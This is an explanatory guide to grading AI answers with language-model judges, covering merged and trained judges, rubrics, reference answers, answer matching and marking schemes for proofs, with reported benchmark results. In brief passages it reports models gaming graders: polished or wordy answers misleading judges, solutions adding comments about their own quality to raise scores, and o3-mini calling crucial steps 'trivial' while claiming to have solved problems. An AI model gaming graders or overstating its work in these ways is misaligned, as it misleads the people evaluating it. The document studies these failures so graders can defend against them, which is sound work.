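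The obvious next step would be to train one model on both kinds of data. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same model, one to score and one to compare, and merged them. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and the simplest way to merge two models is to average each weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{compare}}$$

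If a weight is 0.2 in the scoring judge and 0.6 in the comparing judge, it becomes 0.4 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The final judges come from a variant of this formula that worked slightly better.

With Mixtral, the larger of two base models, the merged judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.625 for a judge trained only to score and 0.595 for one trained on both tasks together. On pairs that people had judged, the merged judge's average accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 75.4% for a judge trained only to compare and 75.3% for one trained on both tasks together. Merging two scoring judges gave no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two tasks rather than just averaging out the quirks of individual models, though the researchers can't fully explain it.

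Agreement with human scores is the most informative result, because those scores didn't come from GPT-4. On FLASK's questions, the correlation with human raters was 0.449 for the first Prometheus, 0.555 for the larger Prometheus 2 model, and 0.679 for GPT-4.

### Elaborate wrong answers

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests directly whether a judge prefers style to correctness. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each prompt has three versions of a good answer and three of a bad one: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The good answer is more elaborate than the bad one in the easy pairs and less elaborate in the hard pairs, so a judge that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. The 2024 paper tested nearly 40 reward models, which are judges whose scores guide another model's training. Even the leading ones struggled to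 beat guessing when style favoured the bad answer.

In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a family of judges that follow a supplied rubric and can score an answer, compare two, or decide whether a statement about an answer is true. They sampled 20,000 varied examples from public datasets that already had scores or correct answers, added rubrics where there were none, and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, work through each example. They then trained the judges on its reasoning from the roughly 14,000 cases where its verdict matched the existing label. This ties the verdicts to outside labels more firmly than in Prometheus, although some of those labels also came from models.

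They compared R3 with Prometheus 2 and with RM-R1, another family from 2025. RM-R1 is among the judges that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes as writing their own principles, rubrics or critiques before giving a verdict. These are the judges' accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion | 68.8% | 41.3% | 27.5 |
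| Qwen3, 14 billion, no judge training | 87.9% | 72.3% | 15.6 |
| R3, from the same Qwen3 model | 90.3% | 74.9% | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14 billion, no judge training | 84.3% | 65.4% | 18.9 |
| R3, from the same distilled model | 89.3% | 73.1% | 16.2 |
| RM-R1, from the same distilled model | 86.2% | 74.4% | 11.8 |
| RM-R1, distilled, 32 billion | 89.5% | 76.7% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no judge training | 87.0% | 61.7% | 25.3 |
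| o4-mini, no judge training | 92.0% | 78.0% | 14.0 |

Prometheus 2 did worse than chance on the hard pairs, so balancing response length in its training data had not stopped style from misleading it. The newer judges did far better, but much of their advantage came from the models they started with. Training Qwen3 as an R3 judge made it slightly more accurate, by about the same amount on easy and hard pairs, so it was still just as sensitive to style. When R3 and RM-R1 started from the same distilled model, RM-R1's training narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs more. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest accuracy on hard pairs in the table, despite having no special training as a judge.

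Worked reasoning and rubrics both mattered a great deal in R3's training. The full method averaged 83.5% on the benchmark, compared with 76.3% for a version trained without rubrics and 71.2% for one trained without the worked reasoning. Both of those versions scored below the original Qwen3 model's 81.5%, so training a judge on the wrong material can make it worse.

Other recent systems use one model to write a rubric and another to apply it. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trained such a pair, and *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) improved on it by training the two models in turn, scoring 63.2 against 60.3 on a writing benchmark that neither system was trained for. But a rubric can also make a judge less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested a small judge from the OpenRubrics family on RewardBench 2, which covers areas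 including factuality, mathematics and safety. The judge scored 56.5% with no rubric and 51.3% with one from its partner model, and its accuracy on factuality fell from 50.9% to 45.3%.

### Is a cheap general model enough?

Training a judge would be unnecessary if an inexpensive general model could already apply a rubric well. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The questions cover eight subjects and call for ten short answers, ten essays and four drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol, an expensive model, extracted the official scoring standards from the exam papers.

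Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem. Lin added a blank answer sheet and one containing the official answers. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded all eight sheets three times, giving 3,456 grades.

More effort raised Luna's marks as an exam candidate from 79% to 93%, but changed the average mark a judge gave by at most 0.6 percentage points. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between judges explained only 0.2%. Six configurations of more expensive models gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper models. Lin also found no sign that judges favoured answers from their own model family.

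In this study, "rubric" means the whole official scoring standard, including the official answer where there is one. Lin separated the two on 12 of the questions. The measure below is the share of variation in scores that reflects the answers rather than the judges, so 1 means that the judges are interchangeable:

| What the judge received | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| Criteria, score levels and official answer | 0.880 |
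| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent, and extra reasoning effort began to help. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but largely lost that ability on questions they could only check against the official answer. The judges here needed the official answer more than the criteria, which fits the results for FLASK and Prometheus.

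The finding applies best to short exam questions with an official answer. The judges gave all six models' essays almost the same marks, whatever guidance they had. Without human markers, Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges had missed the differences. In the second experiment, only five of the 12 questions produced answers that differed enough to test how well the judges could tell them apart.

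Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. The judges gave the blank sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% on average, but those are the easiest sheets to grade. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap and expensive judges tend to make mistakes on the same cases, and that juries of different judges didn't help. Judges that make the same mistakes would also look interchangeable in Lin's analysis.

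Lin's evidence on style is encouraging but indirect. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, yet the two models received almost the same average mark. If judges rewarded length alone, Sonnet should have scored higher. But Sonnet's answers could have been slightly worse, with their length making up the difference. Polishing the style of a wrong answer would have been a more direct test, but nobody did this.

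### Criteria that leave more to the judge

The judge's capability matters much more when it has no answer key and the criterion is open to dispute. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 verdicts, each on whether an answer met one criterion taken from a user's instructions. Four strong judges first assessed each list of criteria, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then reassessed the rest. Criteria on which they now agreed went into the easy set. Those still in dispute went into the hard set only if two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reached the same verdict.

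On a measure where guessing scores 50%, 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 65% on the easy set, and the best large models scored about 90%. On the hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 56%, GPT-5.1 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%. The o3 score is inflated because o3 helped set the labels, and human annotators agreed with only 85% of a sample of those labels. The figures also overstate how often judges err in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the easiest criteria to judge. Even so, the range from 56% to 83% is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the judge's intelligence doesn't matter.

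The judges in the two studies had different tasks. Lin's judges had an official answer and mainly had to recognise a match, and even the cheap ones were recent models. Pan and colleagues' judges had to decide what a vague instruction required and whether a long answer had done it. Checking the work of AI agents raises similar problems. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even leading models made substantial errors when checking criteria for research and programming tasks, and that weaker judges were very sensitive to the prompt's wording.

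A small model may be able to distinguish more than its written verdicts show. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether answers to science questions met individual criteria. Its written verdicts had a macro F1 of 0.443, no better than a judge can get by always giving the same verdict. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. This raised macro F1 to 0.835 without changing the model. An 8-billion-parameter version reached only 0.609 with written verdicts.

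GPT-4o supplied the labels treated as correct here, so this again measures agreement with a larger model. Half the answers were reference answers and the other half came from one small model, so the classifier may have done somewhat better by learning to tell the two sources apart. The approach is promising for someone who already has thousands of labelled verdicts on similar questions, but offers little to someone with a new rubric and no labels.

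### Trained judges outside their training format

A small judge trained for grading is also less adaptable than a general model of the kind Lin used. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested the first Prometheus and three other trained judges on one another's tasks. Each did well on its own test. But when comparing two answers, Prometheus was right in 25% of cases on one dataset and 29% on another, compared with 84% and 76% for GPT-4. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised Prometheus's accuracy to 54% and 45%.

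Polished answers also misled the trained judges. On the four adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, Prometheus was right 17% to 33% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time. The other three trained judges also scored below 50% on all four parts. Instructions to assess one specific quality, such as factuality or toxicity, made little difference to Prometheus's judgments, which is a serious failure in a judge meant to follow rubrics.

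Huang and colleagues suggest that training turned these judges into classifiers for one kind of data. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can't write feedback, on the same examples. DeBERTa reached a correlation of 0.813 on Prometheus's test with new rubrics, compared with 0.869 for Prometheus. A high score on that test therefore doesn't require much understanding of the rubric.

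Prometheus 2 added the ability to compare answers, but the paper acknowledges that an open judge trained in one or two formats loses the flexibility to use others, such as a ten-point scale or a checklist. Someone with a list of criteria like HealthBench's would therefore need a different judge or further training. R3 covers more formats, including true-or-false verdicts, and its results on the hard pairs show that the worst of these failures can be avoided.

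Trained judges can also become outdated. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, using solutions from older, weaker models. Every judge was less accurate on solutions from stronger models. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, so the old training data caused part of the drop. Some of it may also have occurred because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The retrained judges were still about as accurate on the older models' solutions. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that weren't in their training data.

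A grader can limit these risks by accepting a trained judge's verdict only when the judge assigns it a high probability. Huang and colleagues did this with a small judge and sent the remaining cases to GPT-4. The combination matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. This approach works only if the second judge gets right what the first gets wrong, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* recommends checking on labelled examples how often the two make the same mistakes.

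## Give the judge a reference answer for questions with a definite result

In the tests of FLASK and Prometheus, and in Lin's exam study, removing the reference answer did more harm than removing the rubric. A reference is most useful when a question has a definite result, such as a number, a name or a date. The judge then only has to decide whether two results are the same, so tone and layout should matter much less than they do in a general impression of quality. But the judge can still get the comparison wrong, and the reference itself can be wrong.

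### Ten mathematics questions

The best-known evidence is a small 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues. For each of ten mathematics questions, they had GPT-4 compare one answer from LLaMA-13B with one from Vicuna-13B in both orders, which gave 20 cases. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 failed in 14 cases. It failed in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before comparing the answers. It failed in 3 when it first solved the problem without seeing the answers and the researchers then put its solution into the judging prompt as a reference.

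GPT-4 misjudged answers to some problems it could solve. In one, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but wrote that they add up to $295 and declared the second assistant right. When given only the question, it answered $280.

This probably happened because a language model predicts each word from all the preceding text. By the time GPT-4 reached the total, "$295" was already in the prompt, which made it a more likely continuation. Telling GPT-4 to work independently doesn't remove the number from the prompt. Another problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10, which are the 19 integers from −14 to 4. One assistant found the right range but counted 20. GPT-4 had been told to solve the problem first, but it copied that assistant's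 working, including the miscount, and rejected the other assistant's correct answer. If GPT-4 writes its solution before it sees the answers, it can't copy their mistakes.

Twenty cases can show little more than the direction of the effect. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates would be about 48% to 85% with the ordinary prompt, 15% to 52% when GPT-4 solved the problem first, and 5% to 36% with the reference. The reference very probably helped, but the experiment can't show that it works better than having GPT-4 solve the problem first. The real uncertainty is larger because each question appears twice.

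### From reference to verdict

A grader can leave much of the comparison to an ordinary program:

1. Obtain a reference answer and have someone who understands the question check it. Write down which other forms are acceptable and how much rounding to allow.
2. Tell the model to end with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", so that a program can find the result.
3. Have the program compare the result with the reference, first as text and then, for mathematics, by value.
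4. Send every answer that did not match to a judge, along with the question and the reference.

Suppose the question asks for the exact length of the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 2 and 4. The reference answer is 2√5.

| Final answer | Same text? | Same value? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2√5 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| √20 | No | Yes | Correct |
| √(2² + 4²) | No | Yes | Correct, unless the question asked for the simplest form |
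| "Twice the square root of five" | No | The program can't read it | The judge should accept it |
| 4.47 | No | No, it is about 0.002 too small | Incorrect here, but correct if the question allowed rounding |
| c² = 20 | No | No | Incorrect, because the answer stops before finding the length |
| 20 | No | No | Incorrect |

The program compares √20 with the reference answer, 2√5, by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. The difference is zero because √20 is √4 × √5, or 2√5, so the program accepts an answer that a text comparison alone would have marked wrong.

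In answer matching, the judge checks whether a model's answer matches the reference answer. This lets a grader ask open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones, where a model can sometimes narrow down the options by elimination. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had several judges each use the reference to mark an answer true or false, then combined their verdicts by vote.

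Some benchmarks don't use a judge at all. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) uses only questions with an objectively correct answer and scores them without a judge, arguing that judges make mistakes on hard questions and favour long answers and their own answers. Its prompts ask for the result in an easily readable form, such as between double asterisks. A persuasive tone can't raise the score, but White and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to follow the formatting instructions to get credit.

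### What strict matching misses

That requirement can cause problems. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had 36 open models answer questions from 15 benchmarks and end with "Final answer:". They compared a program's verdicts with those of a large language model that was given the reference answers. The language model's verdicts agreed with people's on 97.5% of a sample.

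The program underestimated most models, by very different amounts. Llama 3 70B lost 30 percentage points on mathematics, nearly all because the program couldn't find a result in the required format. Qwen3 32B lost 24 points on multiple-choice questions, where the program usually found a result but failed to match it to the reference. This lowered the model's average rank by about 18 places out of 36. On questions about a passage of text, Gemma 3 models followed the format almost perfectly but still lost up to 31 points, often because their answers were wordier than the reference. Strict matching is therefore also sensitive to style, but it penalises wordiness instead of rewarding it.

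The researchers also trained a small model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. It has 210 million parameters and gives only a probability that the answer is correct, with no written explanation. They tried using it for every answer, and only for those in which the program found no result:

| Type of question | Program only | Small model when the program finds no result | Small model for every answer |
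|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Using the model only for answers the program couldn't read recovered a small part of the lost accuracy, because most errors came from results the program had read and wrongly rejected. The fourth step above therefore sends every unmatched answer to the judge. Accepting the program's matches is safer, since its mistakes mostly lowered scores.

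This small model did about as well as much larger general judges. On the MATH benchmark it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.6% for Qwen3 14B and 94.1% for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the same large model labelled both its training data and the test. Still, the result fits Lin's finding that a judge doesn't have to be expensive to recognise a match with an official answer. The judge does need some ability or training, though. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters and no training as a judge, was right only 58.7% of the time on the same benchmark.

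### How much a reference improves accuracy

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each question comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, and at least two people checked every label marking an answer as correct or incorrect. The judge saw one answer at a time and decided whether it was correct, so guessing would score 50%.

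| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 44.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 80.2% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 75.0% | 83.3% |

A reference answer cut the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge's error rate from 21% to 4%. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged better with a reference than the 235-billion-parameter model did without one. The smallest Llama model did not improve, presumably because it couldn't compare an answer with the reference.

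Math-Verify, a widely used program for comparing mathematical answers, was right 67% of the time across the whole set. It was right on 86% of numerical answers but only 52% of answers in words, which it was not designed to handle. Judges from the better model families with at least a few billion parameters were right about 90% of the time on answers in words.

Yan and colleagues also made a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judges, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, less than Math-Verify's 76.0% and barely more than the 70.9% a judge would get by rejecting every answer, since 709 of the 1,000 are wrong. The set exaggerates how often judges fail in ordinary use, because it leaves out every answer on which the five agreed.

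Judges do even better on short factual questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched one human annotator's in 98.0% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question.

### Who should write the reference?

The reference answer in the 2023 experiment was GPT-4's own solution, which takes almost no effort to produce but can help only if GPT-4 gets the question right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the judge answers the question wrong.

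Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts at the end of the first year. The researchers added MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, with corrected reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

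Five of the six models then acted as judges, scoring one answer at a time with no reference, their own answer as the reference, or a human-written one. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the annotators and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. It covers only the questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly:

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written answer |
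|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Yi 1.5, 34 billion | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a human-written reference, the judges were not much better than chance on these questions, and using their own answers as references made little consistent difference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.52 with its own answer and 0.59 with a human-written one. Having the judge solve the problem first therefore takes little extra work and improves grading on questions it can answer, but it fails on the questions where the judge most needs help.

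A model can write the reference, as long as a person checks it. On questions that people had confirmed GPT-4o answered correctly, the five judges' overall agreement with the annotators was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, and the margins of error overlap. With no reference, agreement was 0.46. But checking saves work only when the model is right. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so someone would have had to correct the rest or write new answers.

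Some human work seems unavoidable when the model under test is as good as the judge. One alternative to references is to have people label a few answers and use those labels to correct the judge's bias on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, any such method still needs at least half as many human labels as an evaluation without a judge. References use human effort more efficiently, because one checked answer can be used to grade any number of models.

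### Wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found faults in 15. Some gave the wrong result, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning. Anyone who used MT-Bench's standard prompts for those questions was grading against the faulty references.

To measure the damage, the researchers edited correct references to include an error that changed the result, but kept their style. The judges' agreement with the annotators fell to 0.21, less than half its level with no reference. A reference from an unrelated question did not cause this drop, and agreement was 0.50. The judges could apparently ignore an obviously irrelevant reference, but a plausible wrong one led them to reject correct answers.

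A wrong reference also affects every model that answers the question, and it hurts the best ones most because they are most likely to give the correct result. One way to find such errors is to look for questions on which several strong models give the same answer but the reference differs. The models may share a mistake, so someone still has to work through these questions, but checking only them is much faster than rechecking every reference.

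### When the judge trusts itself over the reference

Some of Krumdick and colleagues' judges detected that a reference was wrong and overruled it. That helped in those cases, but a judge that overrules references may also overrule a correct one.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who never played football. They paired each reference with one answer that agreed with it and one that didn't. The judge's task was to follow the reference it had, so it should mark an answer naming Joyce John II as correct when the reference also named him.

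They tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The drop was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false reference was a random answer of the same kind:

| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with a random false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
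| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges did worst when both the reference and the answer were false, often rejecting answers that plainly matched the reference. Accuracy dropped less when the false references were more plausible, and GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 77.1% in that case. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points in any of these tests, so this problem may be much smaller for judges at least as capable as GPT-5.

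The judges' own beliefs seem to cause the drop. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the drop almost disappeared. It was also small for facts that change quickly, which a judge is probably less certain about. This is reassuring for questions about recent events, where a reference is most likely to be newer than the judge's knowledge.

Instructions helped only partly. A more direct prompt reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points with random false references but reduced it with plausible ones. A model that wasn't trained to reason may use the extra steps to justify its own answer.

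We can't infer from these results how often judges reject a *correct* reference, because nearly all the replacements were false and many were absurd. The finance questions are better evidence. GPT-4o had got the questions in the table wrong, yet its agreement with the annotators was 0.81 when it had a correct reference, so it must usually have followed the reference. Those references included full working, while Lee and colleagues' were only names or short phrases. Including the working may make a judge more likely to accept a reference that contradicts its own answer, but neither study tested that.

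Another option is to leave the question out of the prompt, to make the judge less likely to answer it. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a version of their small model this way, mainly to save time and cover more kinds of task. Accuracy stayed at 93.9% on mathematics and fell slightly on multiple choice, from 97.7% to 97.3%. It fell more, from 89.2% to 84.2%, on questions about a passage, where the meaning of an answer depends more on the question. They didn't test whether leaving out the question makes a judge follow a false reference more faithfully.

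### Different forms and unfinished answers

Even good judges sometimes reject a correct answer because it looks different from the reference. In *VerifyBench*, GPT-4o was right 94.8% of the time on numerical answers overall, but 87.1% when the answer contained several numbers. It was right 90.2% of the time on algebraic expressions, but 78.1% on equations. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected equivalent expressions that weren't simplified and lists whose values were in a different order from the reference, even when order didn't matter. A grader can prevent many of these errors by first comparing values with a program and by telling the judge whether order and simplification matter.

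The judge also needs rules for answers that say too little or too much. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave their human annotators clear ones. If the reference is "December 20", "December" is incorrect because it is less specific. "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the place isn't wrong, and wordiness alone never makes an answer incorrect.

However, if a judge accepts any answer that contains the reference, a model can gain credit by hedging among several candidates. Under the judging prompt in *Why Don't You Know?*, an answer such as "X or Y" is incorrect unless every candidate is right. The prompt also has a separate label for refusals, to distinguish them from wrong answers.

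Unfinished answers are harder to grade because a long, mostly correct solution can seem to deserve credit. In the triangle example, "c² = 20" is true and only one step from the result. But if the grader gives partial credit for it, the score no longer measures how often the model reaches the right result.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* that a model can solve the steps of a problem and still fail the whole problem. They had a model break 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps, each with its own answer, and tested six other models on the steps and on the whole problems. The six models each showed this pattern on 33% to 48% of the problems. They solved every step they were tested on at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given the list of steps and all their answers. On one problem, Qwen3 8B solved both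 steps in all eight attempts, then failed the whole problem in all eight attempts when given both answers.

The researchers had chosen problems on which one of the six models had earlier solved the steps but not the whole problem, so these shares are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary problems. They also graded with a program, because judges can accept invalid answers too readily, and the program made some mistakes. After they removed problems that a language model had flagged as possible grading or formatting errors, the range fell to 24% to 37%. But the finding still suggests that correct steps are weak evidence that a model could have solved the whole problem. A judge that only needs to check the result should see the final answer without the working. Checking whether the working is sound requires a different kind of grading.

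### What style can still gain

When a program makes the comparison, a confident tone or a neat list has no effect, as long as the program can read the result. When a judge reads the whole answer, style can still have some effect. Zhang's judges had a reference, but a sentence of filler still changed a few of their verdicts, though some of those changes may have been random. *VerifyBench* and *No Free Labels* don't provide a flip rate to compare with those for single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison, because they measured accuracy on the models' original answers, not on polished versions.

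Krumdick and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and the gap was especially large when they had no reference or used their own answer as one. A human-written reference narrowed it. Part of the gap may come from a preference for a familiar style, but part must come from the judge repeating its own mistake, which a correct reference would reveal. The researchers warn that model-written references may increase this favouritism even after someone has checked them. References from people or a different model are therefore safer when the same model is both judge and competitor.

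## Grade proofs and written reasoning

A reference answer lets a judge check a model's result, but not how the model reached it. When a question asks for a proof, it already states the conclusion, so there is no result to check and the grade depends on whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), people checked models' solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The final answers were correct far more often than the reasoning was sound. Some solutions generalized a pattern from a few cases without proving it.

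A solution can contain a reasoning error and still give a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a reasoning error. In 22 of them, the error was in an abandoned or corrected line of thought, in a side remark, or in a calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. The other two had no valid argument for their answer, but a judge that compared only final answers couldn't have distinguished them from the 22.

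A judge that reads the reasoning can still miss the error. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and broke the reasoning while keeping the right answer. They deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed a fact from the question, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine judges graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

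When both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, every judge was right at least 97% of the time. When only the reasoning was wrong, Claude Fable 5 detected 83% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 52% and OpenAI's older o1 25%. All the judges did poorly on solutions with deleted steps. People did little better than chance on those too, so part of the problem may be disagreement about how much working a solution has to show.

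The right answer itself also seems to sway judges. They often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. When Sun and colleagues took four open models and replaced the internal activations produced by the right answer with those produced by a wrong one, many verdicts changed, even though the written reasoning was the same.

A fluent proof with one false step is hard to grade for the same reason. Its conclusion is true and nearly all its steps are sound. A judge able to prove the result can fill the gap without noticing that the author didn't, and confident writing makes the gap easier to miss. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, and that o3-mini often called crucial steps "trivial" instead of proving them.

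### Writing a marking scheme

A marking scheme is a question-specific rubric that divides a proof into steps and gives points for each. The total is usually 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. To make and use one, a grader can:

1. Find at least one complete reference solution, and more if the problem has several natural approaches.
2. Divide it into milestones, which are claims that a proof has to establish, and assign points that add up to 7. The difficult steps should earn the most.
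3. List the work that earns nothing, such as restating the problem or checking a few examples.
4. Set the deductions for gaps and errors, and decide whether work that builds on an error can still earn points.
5. Say how to treat other methods. A complete proof by any valid method should get 7, and an incomplete one should get points for equivalent milestones.
6. Have the judge check whether each step follows before it adds up any points.

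*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) gives a grading scheme for a problem from the USAMO, the United States' national math Olympiad. A proof loses 1 point for a minor gap, gets at most 5 points if its argument for the main lemma (an intermediate result) is flawed, and gets at most 3 if it stops partway.

A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) uses the reference solution as an anchor for "sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that the reference shows one sufficient set of steps and a proof can take another route. The prompt in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) states the same point twice, which suggests that judges need to be reminded of it.

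*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) has useful rules for checking the steps of a proof. A proof may cite a well-known theorem if it states the theorem correctly and shows that its conditions hold. It must prove each lemma in a form strong enough for its later use. The judge must also ignore any comments in the solution about its own quality, so that a model can't raise its score by adding them.

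Models can draft marking schemes, but people should check them. Experts judged about 85% of the model-written schemes in Ma and colleagues' dataset to be reasonable and of high quality. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the team behind MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent contests, had to substantially revise most of its schemes for the 2026 USAMO, and that small flaws in wording often misled the judges.

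### A plain proof and a polished one

Suppose the task is to prove that if $p$ is a prime number greater than 3, then $p^2 - 1$ is a multiple of 24. This is the plain proof:

> $p$ is odd, so $p-1$ and $p+1$ are consecutive even numbers, and one of them is a multiple of 4. Their product is a multiple of 8. One of $p-1$, $p$ and $p+1$ is a multiple of 3, and it isn't $p$. So $p^2-1 = (p-1)(p+1)$ is a multiple of 8 and of 3. These have no common factor, so it is a multiple of 24.

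The polished one has a heading for each stage:

> *Factorisation.* We write $p^2-1 = (p-1)(p+1)$.
>
> *Divisibility.* Since $p$ is odd, both factors are even, and the product is divisible by 4. One of the three consecutive integers $p-1$, $p$, $p+1$ is divisible by 3, and it cannot be $p$ because $p$ is prime. The product is therefore also divisible by 6.
>
> *Conclusion.* By the multiplicative property of divisibility, the product is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24, which completes the proof.

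Every statement about $p^2-1$ in the polished proof is true, but the rule in its last sentence is wrong. For example, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The rule works only when the two divisors have no common factor greater than 1, like 8 and 3.

| Milestone | Points | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes $p^2-1$ as $(p-1)(p+1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows that both factors are even | 1 | 1 | 1 |
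| Shows that one factor is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shows that the product is a multiple of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Combines 8 and 3 correctly to get 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **7** | **4** |

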